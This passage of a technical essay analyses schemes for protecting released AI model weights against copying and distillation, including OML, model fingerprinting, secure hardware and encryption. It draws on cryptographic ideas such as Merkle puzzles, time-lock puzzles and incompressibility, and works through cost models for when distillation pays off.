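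Even a correct version of this argument would cover only attackers who reverse-engineer the program, not those who train their own model on the N authorised answers. An attacker can work out all the weights of a logistic model with two inputs from three answers, and obfuscation wouldn't prevent this because it leaves the answers unchanged. The theorem therefore needs a limit on N to hold for every model, but it doesn't include one.

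An older result comes closer to what OML needs. *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2012) showed how to let someone compute f(x) for many inputs x without learning anything else about f or x. One application is *token-based obfuscation*, in which the user can run the program on an input only after the owner has encoded it. The security proof assumes that the learning with errors problem is hard, so it doesn't need indistinguishability obfuscation.

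Users of a model released this way would be in the same position as API customers: they would learn nothing beyond its authorised answers, but could still distil the model from them. The owner would also have to see each question to encode it. The method works in theory for any function computable in polynomial time, but Cheng and colleagues consider this type of encryption far too inefficient for large models.

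### How many answers are too many

Cheng and colleagues also try to calculate how many answers an owner can safely authorise. Their formula uses the *pseudo-dimension* d of a family of models. This is roughly the largest number of questions on which the family can produce every pattern of high and low answers. For linear models, d is the number of adjustable weights, including the constant.

Suppose that M belongs to the family, its answers are numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker gets answers to N random questions. The attacker then picks the member of the family that fits those answers best. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average squared error is at most ε if:

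- N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The paper doesn't specify the constant C. If d is one billion, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the formula gives 10⁹ / 0.01, or about 10¹¹ answers, before multiplying by C. The log term adds less than 5 to d.

Distillation in practice needs far fewer answers than the formula's 10¹¹. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train R1's student models, which is 125,000 times fewer. Even if every token counted as a separate answer, at 5,000 tokens per example the total would be four billion, still 25 times fewer than 10¹¹.

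The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek's students didn't have to match R1 to within a given squared error. But even when that is the goal, the formula can give a figure that is far too high. If M's answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a program that always answered 0.5 would have an average squared error of about 0.083, which meets the target of 0.1 without any authorised answers.

The formula gives a number of answers that is always *enough* for one particular learner. An owner who authorises more than that is unsafe if the attacker has enough compute to find the best fit, but an owner who authorises fewer isn't necessarily safe, because a different learner may need far fewer. If a model's answer switches from no to yes at some point, twenty well-chosen questions can locate that point to within about a millionth, whereas doing the same with random questions would take around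 a million.

Attackers have other advantages that the formula leaves out. DeepSeek's student models were already capable language models before they were trained on R1's answers. An attacker who has a released model may also be able to start from its weights. If the scheme only suppresses an ability, a few authorised answers might restore it, much as a little Korean text restored the suppressed Korean in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

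Learning theory has lower bounds on how many answers any learner needs. These bounds show that *some* model in a family is hard to learn, but the developer's model may be one of the easy ones. To set a safe N, a developer would need a lower bound for its own model that holds against attackers who already have other models.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless use this theory to put a minimum price on copying. In a design they call Melange, the owner protects a small part of the model with secure hardware or encryption and obfuscates the rest. An attacker has to pay for enough answers to learn the protected part, at a total cost of:

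- (price per answer) · (number of answers) + (cost of training)

They say the owner can control the minimum cost "no matter how clever and how powerful the attacker is". The formula for the total is reasonable, but calculating the minimum requires knowing how many answers the best attacker needs. At one cent each, 10¹¹ answers would cost $1 billion, while 800,000 would cost $8,000.

### Ways to enforce permission

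Cheng and colleagues compare several ways of building an OML model:

| Construction | How it restricts use | Extra compute | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Scatters the check through disguised code | Almost none | Nobody untangling the code |
| Secure hardware | Runs the check and the model inside a TEE | Moderate | The chip's manufacturer |
| Homomorphic encryption | Only the owner can decrypt answers | 1,000 to 100,000 times | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
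| Fingerprints with deposits | Penalises unauthorised use afterwards | Almost none | Hosts having money to lose |

Software obfuscation hides code without any proof that it will stay hidden. In one version, the developer replaces the activation function max(z, 0) with max(z, 1 − v), where v is 1 for a valid permission token and 0 for an invalid one. An invalid token produces wrong values that spread through the network and spoil the answer. But an attacker who finds the altered function only has to change it back. Cheng and colleagues say that a determined team will eventually break any such obfuscation.

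Secure hardware gives much stronger protection. The owner encrypts the model, and only the TEE has the key. The program inside can also limit the number of questions to N without the owner learning what anyone asked. But users need a compatible device, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in TEEs. Cheng and colleagues expected TEEs on data-centre GPUs to reach customers through cloud companies first, in which case the model would no longer run on the user's own machine.

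Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user runs the encrypted model and sends the encrypted result to the owner, who decrypts it if the permission token is valid. Llama-3-8B took 0.031 seconds per token in the TaylorMLP tests. A 1,000-fold slowdown would increase that to 31 seconds, and a 100,000-fold slowdown to about 52 minutes.

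The owner also sees every answer, which many hospitals would not accept. The owner needs proof that the encrypted result came from running the model, because otherwise a user could send in some of the encrypted weights and get them back decrypted. Cheng and colleagues treat this proof as optional.

### Fingerprints and deposits

The version that Cheng and colleagues actually built, OML 1.0, doesn't prevent unauthorised use. It tries to detect it instead:

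1. Before release, the owner trains the model to give particular responses to a set of secret questions. These pairs are its fingerprints.
2. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence and pays a deposit. It has to get permission for every question its customers ask.
3. Testers pose as customers and ask the secret questions.
4. If the host gives the secret response without having obtained permission for that question, it loses money from its deposit.

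If a host skips permission for a fraction α of questions, the chance that n independent tests catch it is:

- 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A host that skips 10% of questions has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of passing 50 tests, so the owner catches it 99.5% of the time. If the host receives ten million questions and each costs it a cent to answer, skipping 10% saves it $10,000. A penalty of about $10,050 would then be enough to make cheating unprofitable on average.

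The formula assumes that every fingerprint still works. When Cheng and colleagues put 1,024 fingerprints into a 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, 712 survived. At that survival rate, 50 tests would catch the same host about 97% of the time. Each test also reveals its fingerprint to the host, so the owner needs a large supply. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using responses to which the model assigns fairly low probability, so the owner can add many fingerprints without harming performance.

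A host that tries to evade the tests is a much bigger problem. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that such a host could almost completely evade most of the ten recent fingerprinting schemes they tested while keeping the model useful. Several of these researchers had also worked on OML. Deposits also do nothing about people who never signed a licence, or who use the model privately where no tester can reach it.

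### Whether fingerprints survive copying

Quantisation usually doesn't remove a model's fingerprint, because it changes the model's behaviour very little. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested watermarks that were trained into a model's weights and appear as statistical patterns in its text. The watermarks were about as easy to detect at 4 bits as at 8, but a few steps of fine-tuning could remove them.

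*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The method adds text to multiple-choice questions until the model gives an answer it would normally be unlikely to give, and then checks whether a suspect model gives the same one. Across four families of models, it distinguished derivatives, such as fine-tuned and quantised copies, from independently trained models with an average AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 for three older methods.

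Distillation is harder for a fingerprint to survive. If the fingerprint appears only in response to a secret question, the student model's training data will probably never include it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that distillation might match a model's performance while removing its fingerprints, and say that fingerprinting methods designed to survive distillation were not yet mature enough for language models.

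A fingerprint has a better chance of reaching the student if it shows up in the model's ordinary answers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train a model to build its conclusions from a secret set of templates when it answers questions on one subject, such as maths or medicine. The templates set the grammatical relations between the ideas, but the wording varies. The owner asks a suspected copy 100 ordinary questions on that subject and claims ownership if more than 22 answers fit a template, a threshold chosen to keep false accusations below one in a thousand. A student went over this threshold when only 5% of its training data came from the chosen subject.

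An attacker who wants the teacher's mathematical ability would therefore probably copy a fingerprint hidden in its maths answers. The model rarely follows the templates on other subjects, so an attacker with no interest in maths would probably avoid copying the fingerprint, perhaps without knowing it was there. An owner could put fingerprints in several subjects, starting with the ones most worth copying.

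A test can report high scores without being able to identify the teacher. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses models' internal attention patterns and reports similarity above 0.98 after distillation, but it compares each student with the model whose weights the student started from. For example, DeepSeek made a 14-billion-parameter student by training a Qwen model on R1's answers, and the student still resembles that Qwen model. This would help Qwen's developer prove where the weights came from, but it wouldn't help R1's developer show that the student was trained on R1's answers.

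*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for a suspect model's teacher without planting anything. It compares the probability that each candidate teacher assigns to the suspect's answers with the probability that other models assign to them. The questions have to resemble those used in the distillation, and the owner may not know what those were.

An API provider can also mark its answers. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling so that a student model trained on the answers favours a secret list of tokens. In tests on school maths problems, the estimated chance that the evidence of distillation was a coincidence was 1%, compared with 9% for an ordinary watermark that left the teacher equally accurate. The method works only if the owner controls the sampling. *Making Open-Source Text LLM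 Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) notes that watermarks added during generation therefore don't work for open models, so developers have to train them into the weights.

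## How does cryptography define security when attacker and honest user have similar compute?

Most definitions in cryptography allow the attacker vastly more computation than the honest user. Some problems need a finer limit than "polynomial time", as *Time Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (2022) points out, because the aim is to make a task require a particular amount of time or memory. Cryptographers have worked on such problems since the 1970s. Their definitions specify who must do the work, which resource it uses, and how much of that resource an attacker can save. The proofs depend on conditions such as exact answers or functions that look random, so their guarantees may not hold in settings without those conditions.

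### Merkle's puzzles

Merkle (1978), in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, showed how two people who have never met can agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper reads everything they send. The method uses puzzles, which are encrypted messages with keys so short that anyone can find them by trial and error. Call the two people Alice and Bob, and the eavesdropper Eve:

1. Alice makes N puzzles and sends them to Bob. Each contains a random identification number and a random secret key, and has about N possible short keys.
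2. Bob picks one puzzle at random, solves it, and sends its identification number back.
3. Alice looks up the secret key that goes with that number, and both now have it.

Eve sees the number too, but she doesn't know which puzzle contains it, so on average she has to solve half of them. Alice and Bob each do work proportional to N, while Eve does work proportional to N².

With a million puzzles and a million possible keys for each, Bob needs on average half a million attempts and Eve needs 2.5 × 10¹¹. At a million attempts per second, Bob takes half a second and Eve takes about three days. If everyone's computers became a thousand times faster, Alice and Bob could use a billion puzzles with a billion possible keys for each. Bob would still take half a second, but Eve would take about eight years.

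Sending the puzzles takes the most resources. At 100 bytes each, a billion puzzles come to 100 gigabytes. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) concludes that this amount of communication probably makes the method impractical.

To prove that Eve has no quicker way, cryptographers replace the encryption with a *random oracle*, an imaginary public function with random outputs. Everyone has to query it one input at a time, and the proof counts only these queries. In this model, Merkle's quadratic gap is also the largest possible. Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, proved that if Alice and Bob each make n queries, Eve can always find the key with about n². The best earlier attack needed about n⁶, so a method that took 10⁹ queries to use might have needed up to 10⁵⁴ to break. Their result lowers that limit to about 10¹⁸.

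Everyday methods of agreeing on a key, such as Diffie–Hellman, have a much larger gap because they use problems with algebraic structure. Barak and Mahmoody note that this structure might also make an unforeseen attack possible. They describe a later version of Merkle's method that replaces the oracle with the assumption that certain functions take exponential time to reverse. Its gap is slightly less than quadratic.

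### Attackers limited to shallow circuits

A security definition can also limit the kind of computation the attacker does, instead of the total amount. In their work on fine-grained cryptography, Degwekar, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan model the attacker as a circuit, a network of logic gates, and limit its depth, the number of gates a signal passes through from input to output. Depth corresponds to running time on a machine that can do any number of steps in parallel.

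An older example by Håstad shows how this works. The function takes n bits and outputs the first bit, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, where 1 + 1 = 0:

- f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = (x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ + xₙ)

So f(1, 0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 0). Computing f takes one layer of gates, because each output depends on at most two inputs. Reversing it requires finding the last input bit, which is the sum of all the outputs. Mathematicians have proved that no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute such a sum when n is large, so security against these attackers needs no unproved assumption. An ordinary computer can reverse f in n steps by working through the bits one after another.

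Degwekar, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan built secret-key encryption and hash functions that are secure against constant-depth attackers, again without assumptions. They also built public-key encryption against NC¹, the class of circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. All its arithmetic is on bits:

- The public key is a square matrix M, and the secret key is a vector k for which M · k = 0.
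- To encrypt 0, the sender adds together a random selection of M's rows. To encrypt 1, the sender also adds a vector t for which t · k = 1.
- The receiver multiplies the result by k, which gives back the original bit.

If M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), then k can be (1, 1) and t can be (1, 0). An encryption of 0 is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and an encryption of 1 is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

A matrix has such a k only if some of its rows are redundant. The proof assumes that NC¹ circuits can't do everything that a certain larger class can, which implies that they can't distinguish these matrices from matrices with no redundant rows. If no rows were redundant, a random selection of rows could sum to any vector, so encryptions of 0 and 1 would look identical. So an attacker who could read messages could also tell the two kinds of matrix apart. An ordinary computer can easily do this by solving linear equations,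 so the scheme doesn't protect against an attacker who has one.

Degwekar, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan suggest using encryption schemes that need no assumptions as an extra layer of security. A sender could encrypt a message with such a scheme, then encrypt the result with a conventional one. Weak attackers would fail even if the conventional scheme's assumption turned out to be false.

Honest users in these schemes still need fewer resources than the attackers. The gap is smaller in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Fine-Grained Security* (2022), which gives a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing why, when honest users and attackers are all NC¹ circuits. Egashira, Wang and Tanaka have also extended the original constructions.

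### Pricing a function, and what a budget buys

A pricing function makes everybody do the same moderate amount of work for each use, so that only heavy users notice the cost. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed this for email after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. The sender would compute a function of the message, the time and the recipient, and the recipient's computer would discard any message without a correct result. The function has to satisfy three conditions:

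- Computing it takes a moderate amount of work.
- Computing it for many inputs takes about as much work per input as computing it for one.
- Checking a result takes very little work.

Their simplest example is finding square roots modulo a prime p, where only remainders after division by p count. If p is 23 and the message turns into the number 13, the sender computes 13⁶ and takes the remainder, 6. The recipient checks that 6² = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. Checking takes one multiplication whatever the prime, while finding the root takes about a thousand by any known method for the 1,024-bit primes Dwork and Naor suggest.

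In another of their examples, a result takes ten seconds to compute, so one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day. That would be plenty for most people but not for a spammer. They thought a broken pricing function would do little harm, because the mail system could switch to a new one. A developer can't replace a model that people have already downloaded.

The condition about many inputs is informal. Later definitions of *moderately hard functions* make it exact by stating how many results a budget buys. Suppose that computing a function takes a chain of c consultations of a random oracle, each using the result of the one before. The definition compares two situations:

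- In the real one, an attacker may consult the oracle b times and do anything with the answers.
- In the ideal one, a simulator may only ask for the function's value on b/c inputs, rounded down.

The function is secure if the simulator can imitate whatever the attacker does so closely that any test has only a tiny probability of telling the two apart. If c is 1,000, an attacker who can consult the oracle a million times gains no more than 1,000 values of the function would give. For an oracle with 256-bit outputs, the probability of telling the two apart is at most a million divided by 2²⁵⁶.

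The comparison with a random function guarantees more than a minimum amount of work per evaluation. It also rules out functions whose output includes a copy of the input. Such a function could take just as much work to compute, but it would be useless for storing passwords, because anyone who stole the stored value could read the password in it.

Other versions of the definition are based on memory use, since specialised chips can compute ordinary hash functions far more cheaply than a laptop. Dodd (2025) points out in *Hash-Dependent Passwords and Memory Hard Functions* that even then, the resources needed per evaluation don't show how safe stored passwords are. If each guess takes one second and a user's password is among the million most common, an attacker with one machine finds it within 12 days.

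### Proofs of work that resist batching

A real hash function is not a random oracle, so the proof above doesn't strictly apply to it. Some proofs of work rely instead on a well-studied problem called *orthogonal vectors*. Given two lists, each with n vectors of 0s and 1s, the problem is to determine whether there is a pair, one vector from each list, that never has a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons, and computer scientists conjecture that no method does substantially better.

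That conjecture concerns the hardest inputs, whereas the challenges in a proof of work are random and could be much easier. To get round this, one turns the question into a polynomial:

1. For vectors u and v, multiply together the numbers 1 − uᵢvᵢ for all positions i. The result is 1 if the vectors never share a 1, and 0 otherwise.
2. Add up the results for all pairs, which gives the number of orthogonal pairs.
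3. As a challenge, ask for the value of this formula when the entries are random numbers modulo a large prime, instead of 0s and 1s.

For example, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) give 1 · 1 · 1 = 1, while (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) give 0 · 1 · 1 = 0.

Suppose somebody could solve random challenges quickly. To solve a hard input, they could draw a random line through it in the space of all inputs. Every other point on the line is, by itself, a random challenge, so they could find the formula's value there. Along the line, the formula is a polynomial in one variable with a fairly low degree, so its values at enough points determine its value at the hard input, much as two points determine a straight line. Solving random challenges quickly would therefore contradict the conjecture.

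A related theorem shows that solving many random challenges together takes about as long per challenge as solving one. Making a challenge takes roughly n steps, solving it takes roughly n², and checking the answer takes roughly n, with some help from the solver.

The argument requires exact answers because it combines values modulo a prime, where a small error is as bad as a large one. A method that produced only good approximations to the formula wouldn't contradict the conjecture, so the proof doesn't show how much work such a method would take.

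In *Towards Permissionless Consensus in the Standard Model via Fine-Grained Complexity*, Ball, Garay and colleagues use the same conjecture as a first step towards running something like Bitcoin without assuming a random oracle. In *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, Komargodski and Weinstein aim to make the work useful in its own right by basing it on matrix multiplication, the main operation in running a language model.

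### Time-lock puzzles

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt messages so that nobody could read them until a later time, such as a sealed bid that stays secret until an auction closes. Making people search for a short key, as in Merkle's puzzles, doesn't guarantee this delay, because a thousand computers can search a thousand times as fast as one. They therefore needed a task whose steps must be done one after another.

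To lock a message, Alice does the following:

1. She picks two secret primes, p and q, and computes n = p · q.
2. She picks a starting number a and a number of steps t, and computes b = a^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after division by n.
3. She adds b to the key K that decrypts the message, and publishes the sum together with n, a and t.

Anyone else has to start from a and square it t times, dividing by n and keeping the remainder each time. No squaring can start before the previous one has finished. Alice has a shortcut because she knows p and q. She computes φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), then e = 2^t mod φ(n), and gets the same b by computing a^e mod n.

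With p = 11 and q = 23, n is 253 and φ(n) is 220. If a = 2 and t = 10, the solver's squarings give:

- 2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

Alice calculates that 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, and that 2¹⁴⁴ mod 253 = 71. If K is 100, she publishes 171, and the solver subtracts 71 to get K.

With only ten steps, the shortcut saves Alice almost no work. With t = 1,000, the solver needs 1,000 squarings, while Alice needs only about twenty multiplications to find that e = 56 and b = 163. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits, because anyone who can factor n can use the shortcut too.

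The puzzle's security assumes that repeated squaring cannot be done faster without factoring n. Rivest and colleagues said only that they knew of no obvious way to spread the work over many computers. Cryptographers have since proved that any speed-up would be as hard as factoring, but only for attackers restricted to certain algebraic operations. Assumptions of this type can fail. In *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*, Peikert and Tang (2024) completely broke one that Lai and Malavolta had proposed the year before.

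Barak and Mahmoody describe a result that rules out time-lock puzzles built only from a random oracle, because a solver who queries the oracle many times in parallel needs about as few rounds as the person who made the puzzle.

Even if the assumption holds, it fixes the number of squarings, not how many years they take. In the late 1990s, Rivest published a puzzle designed to take about 35 years, according to ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017). By 2019, about 15 years early, two solvers had finished it, as Rivest said in his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*.

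### Functions that are costly only without the key

Alice's shortcut separates users who know the factors of n from those who have to do the work. *Symmetrically and Asymmetrically Hard Cryptography* (Biryukov and Perrin, 2017) calls this *asymmetric hardness* and extends it from time to memory and program size. The developer of a deliberately slow model wants something similar, a function that is hard for the public to compute but easy for the owner.

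Their function Diodon makes ordinary users pay in memory:

1. Starting from the input, square repeatedly modulo n, and store a result at regular intervals until the table has M entries.
2. Use the last entry to choose another entry from the table, and hash the two together.
3. Use the hash to choose the next entry, hash again, and repeat this L times.

Users can't predict which entries they will need, because each choice depends on the previous hash. If n has 2,048 bits and M is a million, the table takes up 256 megabytes. Someone who knows the factors of n can calculate any entry directly from the input without storing the table.

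With the simplest settings, the owner and an ordinary user take about the same time, so the owner saves only memory. An ordinary user can save memory only by recalculating entries, and halving the memory about doubles the time. That trade-off comes from a proof about scrypt, the password-hashing function Diodon is based on, and the proof treats the hash function as a random oracle.

Biryukov and Perrin also combine small functions of this kind, which they call plugs, with standard ciphers. In their block cipher Skipper, encrypting each block is slow unless the user knows an RSA private key, which again means knowing the factors of n.

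### Attacks with preparation

Someone who expects to attack many times can save work by preparing. Dwork and Naor warned against pricing functions that allow this, such as *subset sum*. In that example, the mail system publishes a fixed list of numbers, and for each message the sender has to find some that add up to a given total.

With 40 numbers, there are about a trillion subsets to try. But a sender can first store the sums of all subsets of part of the list. For each message, the sender then goes through the subsets of the remaining numbers and looks up the difference in the table. The best size for the table depends on how many messages the sender has:

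| Messages | Numbers covered by the table | Preparation | Steps per message | Total work per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| 1 million | 30 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The spammer ends up paying about a thousandth as much per message as somebody who writes a single letter.

Martin Hellman published the best-known general attack of this kind in 1980. Suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and an attacker knows that victims will encrypt a particular message. Trying keys one by one takes N/2 attempts on average for each victim. Hellman's method works like this:

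1. Start from a random key, encrypt the message, turn the result into another key, and repeat to make a long chain.
2. Store only the first and last keys of the chain, and make many such chains.
3. To attack a victim's encrypted message, continue the chain from it until reaching a stored last key.
4. Go back to the first key of that chain and recalculate it up to the victim's message. The key just before it is usually the right one.

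Chains tend to merge, so the attacker makes many separate tables, each with a different way of turning results into keys. The preparation takes about N steps. With about N^(2/3) stored chains, each attack then takes about N^(2/3) steps. If N is a trillion, the attacker needs a trillion steps of preparation, 100 million stored chains and 100 million steps per victim, compared with 500 billion steps per victim for a plain search. By the third victim, the attacker has used fewer steps in total, including the preparation, than plain searches would have taken. Distillation similarly takes one large effort followed by small ones.

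Cryptographers who study these attacks usually put no limit on the preparation. They limit S, the amount the attacker can store from it, and T, the number of steps the attacker can take after seeing the target. In 1990, Andrew Yao proved that reversing a random permutation of N values requires S · T to be at least about N. So if N is a trillion and the attacker has stored a million values, the attack needs at least about a million steps after the attacker sees the target, however long the preparation took. The proof relies on the permutation being random, because a random permutation has no pattern that a short table could summarise.

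The usual defence is to change the function after the attacker has prepared. Websites add a *salt*, a random string different for every user, to each password before hashing it. A table made for one salt is useless for another, so the attacker would have to prepare separately for every user. By contrast, everyone who downloads a model usually gets the same weights.

### Programs that resist shrinking

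White-box cryptography deals with attackers who hold the program they are attacking. A pay-television company, for instance, may put a decryption program on a customer's device. Even if the customer can't extract the key, they can copy the whole program and share it. One response is to make the program very large and ensure that nobody can replace it with a small one.

Delerablée, Lepoint, Paillier and Rivain introduced this property, *incompressibility*, in 2013. The attacker receives the program and wins by producing another below a stated size that still gives the right output on nearly all inputs. They showed how to achieve incompressibility with the arithmetic used in time-lock puzzles. When n is 253, raising a number to the power 87 and dividing by n leaves the same remainder as raising it to the power 220,087 and dividing by n, because the difference between the exponents is a multiple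 of φ(n) = 220. Roughly speaking, the owner keeps the short exponent and gives users a very long one, which they can't shorten without knowing φ(n). The long exponent also makes the program slower to run.

Bogdanov and Isobe's cipher SPACE (2015) uses a large table instead. As Biryukov and Perrin describe it, the table contains the encryptions of the first 2^t whole numbers under AES, a standard cipher, with t between 8 and 32. Users encrypt by looking up entries. With t = 24 and 16 bytes per entry, the table is about 268 million bytes. The owner needs only the 16-byte AES key and can recalculate any entry from it.

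An attacker can delete part of the table and hope not to need it. If encrypting a block takes 64 unpredictable lookups, the attacker's chance of having every entry is:

| Share of the table kept | Chance of encrypting a block correctly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2⁶⁴ |
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 53% |

A definition therefore needs both a size and a success rate. SPACE's security definition requires that any program smaller than M bits encrypt a random block correctly with probability at most 2⁻ᶻ.

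This protection depends on two features of the cipher. The table's entries look random, so the attacker can't work out a missing entry from the others without breaking AES. Every lookup also has to be exactly right, since one wrong entry ruins the whole block. A language model has neither feature to the same degree. For example, rounding its weights so that they take up a quarter of the space usually does little harm.

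Fouque, Karpman, Kirchner and Minaud proposed the stronger requirement that a shortened program must not even help an attacker tell which of two messages was encrypted. *On Provable White-Box Security in the Strong Incompressibility Model* (2023) shows that for many encryption schemes, including a common way of using block ciphers, nobody can prove from standard assumptions that the scheme meets this requirement. Fouque and colleagues then added a random oracle and proved that the resulting scheme does meet it.

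## Could a definition count preparation and use separately?

Cryptographers who study attacks with preparation count the preparation separately from the later steps. Efficient-inference security and extraction resistance don't do this for released models, but the candidate definition below does. It combines parts of existing definitions to test the idea's limits, and does not come from a published paper. It covers distillation and shows when an attack becomes worthwhile, but proving that a scheme meets it is a separate problem.

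### A game with two costs

As in extraction resistance, the attacker has to finish preparing before seeing any question. The cost function is the one Yang and colleagues use, and quality is measured by risk in Jain and colleagues' sense, the average loss against the correct answers. The game has four steps:

1. The challenger trains a model, generates the keys, and gives the attacker pk and W′.
2. The attacker spends T on preparation and outputs a program P.
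3. The challenger draws new questions from the model's intended task and runs P on them, at an average cost of t per answer.
4. The attacker wins if P's risk is at most (1 + ε) times the released model's, and q answers cost less in total than they would by honest inference:

- T + q · t < q · H

H is the cost of one honest answer. A scheme is secure for q answers at tolerance ε if no attacker wins with more than a small, stated probability.

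T needs no separate limit, because an attacker who spends more than q · H on preparation has already exceeded the limit on total cost. When q is 1, preparation and answer together must cost less than one honest answer. Yang and colleagues set this limit to exclude distillation. When q is ten billion, the limit is high enough to allow distillation.

### When copying starts to pay

Suppose the original model costs 1 unit of compute per token, the released version costs 8, and a student would cost 0.25. It is simplest here to let q count tokens instead of answers. If the attacker distils on a billion tokens, the preparation costs:

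- running the teacher: 8 × 10⁹ units
- training the student: 3 × 0.25 × 10⁹ = 0.75 × 10⁹ units

Each token from the finished student saves 7.75 units, so the attacker breaks even after 8.75 / 7.75, or about 1.13, billion tokens. Someone generating 100,000 tokens a day would take 31 years to reach that point, while a company with 10,000 such customers would take a little over a day. After a trillion tokens, the attacker has used about a thirtieth of the units that honest inference would have required.

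With D training tokens and a student that costs s per token, the break-even point is:

- q* = D · (H + 3s) / (H − s)

The table keeps the student at 0.25 and varies the slowdown and the amount of data:

| Cost of the released model per token | Break-even, 10⁸ training tokens | Break-even, 10⁹ | Break-even, 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no slowdown) | 233 million | 2.33 billion | 233 billion |
| 2 | 157 million | 1.57 billion | 157 billion |
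| 8 | 113 million | 1.13 billion | 113 billion |
| 100 | 101 million | 1.01 billion | 101 billion |

A bigger slowdown lets the attacker break even sooner. It slows preparation, but it also slows every honest token, and the attacker avoids that slowdown once the student is ready. The break-even point depends mainly on D, which the developer doesn't control. D depends on how good the student has to be and how well the attacker distils.

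The slowdown raises the price of the teacher's text. Suppose the original has 70 billion parameters, and the attacker rents a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second for $2 an hour. The whole preparation then costs about $6,800, of which the slowdown accounts for $5,400. To raise the total to $1 million, the developer would have to make the model about 1,300 times slower, and an honest user would wait half an hour for a 1,000-token answer on the same chip. Anyone who can pay still gets the copy. If somebody has already published a billion tokens of the teacher's answers, the next attacker pays only for training and breaks even after 97 million tokens.

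All these figures assume that the student ends up within ε of the released model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would have met this condition on competition maths only if ε were at least 0.36.

Under the inequality, very small savings also count as a win. Rounding a 16-bit model to 4 bits can save more than the rounding costs within one short answer, so almost any scheme that releases 16-bit weights would fail the definition. A developer who wants to stop only large savings can divide the right-hand side by, say, 4. Rounding that cuts the cost to 0.4 of the original then no longer counts as a win, and the distillation example breaks even at five billion tokens.

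### One student for everybody

An attacker can pay to prepare the student and then publish it, so everyone who downloads it has no preparation cost. So q has to include all the tokens that the student's users will ever generate, a number the developer can't know at the time of release.

The total use of a student model could easily be large enough to recover the cost of making it. If people downloaded a student as often as gpt-oss-120b, three million times a month, and each download produced only 400 tokens, the attack in the example would recover its cost within a month. Nobody has to coordinate this, because one company that distils the model for its own use, or one enthusiast with $6,800, is enough to produce the student.

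Transforming the weights differently for each user, the equivalent of salting a password, would not force attackers to repeat their preparation for each version. Every version has to give the same answers as the original, so a student model trained on one would serve the users of all the others.

### What the attacker could do without the release

Suppose a public model already answers within ε of the released one and costs 0.5 units per token. An attacker can output that model with no preparation and win the game. The developer would lose even after releasing a file of random numbers along with a slow program that ignored it. A sensible definition should count only what the release adds, so the attacker should also have to satisfy:

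- T + q · t < B

B is the least compute with which the same person could get q answers of the same quality without W′.

Cheng and colleagues make a similar comparison when they say that removing the authorisation from an OML model should be computationally equivalent to retraining it from scratch. But their extraction game has no term for the computation needed to retrain the model, so a scheme could satisfy either the formal definition or that aim without satisfying the other.

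The extra condition changes what a slowdown can achieve. Suppose that training the same student on ordinary text, without a teacher, takes r times as many tokens as distilling it:

| r | Training without the teacher | Slowdown beyond which the release saves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 billion units | 2.25 times |
| 10 | 7.5 billion units | 6.75 times |
| 40 | 30 billion units | 29.25 times |

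With r at 10, the example's eightfold slowdown is enough to make distilling the worse option for an attacker, since it takes 8.75 billion units and training without a teacher takes 7.5 billion. This is the strongest argument for slow release, and it has merit. But Nvidia's Minitron models needed up to 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch, and at that ratio honest users would have to accept a nearly thirtyfold slowdown. (Those models began as pruned copies of their teacher, which an attacker couldn't make if the scheme really hid the teacher's weights.) Models may also never learn some skills, such as long chains of reasoning, from ordinary text at any realistic value of r.

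Other developers' models lower B further. If a rival has published a model of the same quality that costs 1 unit per token, an attacker can distil that model instead for 1.75 billion units. A slow release therefore protects a model only while it is better than what people can download elsewhere. That may not be long, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

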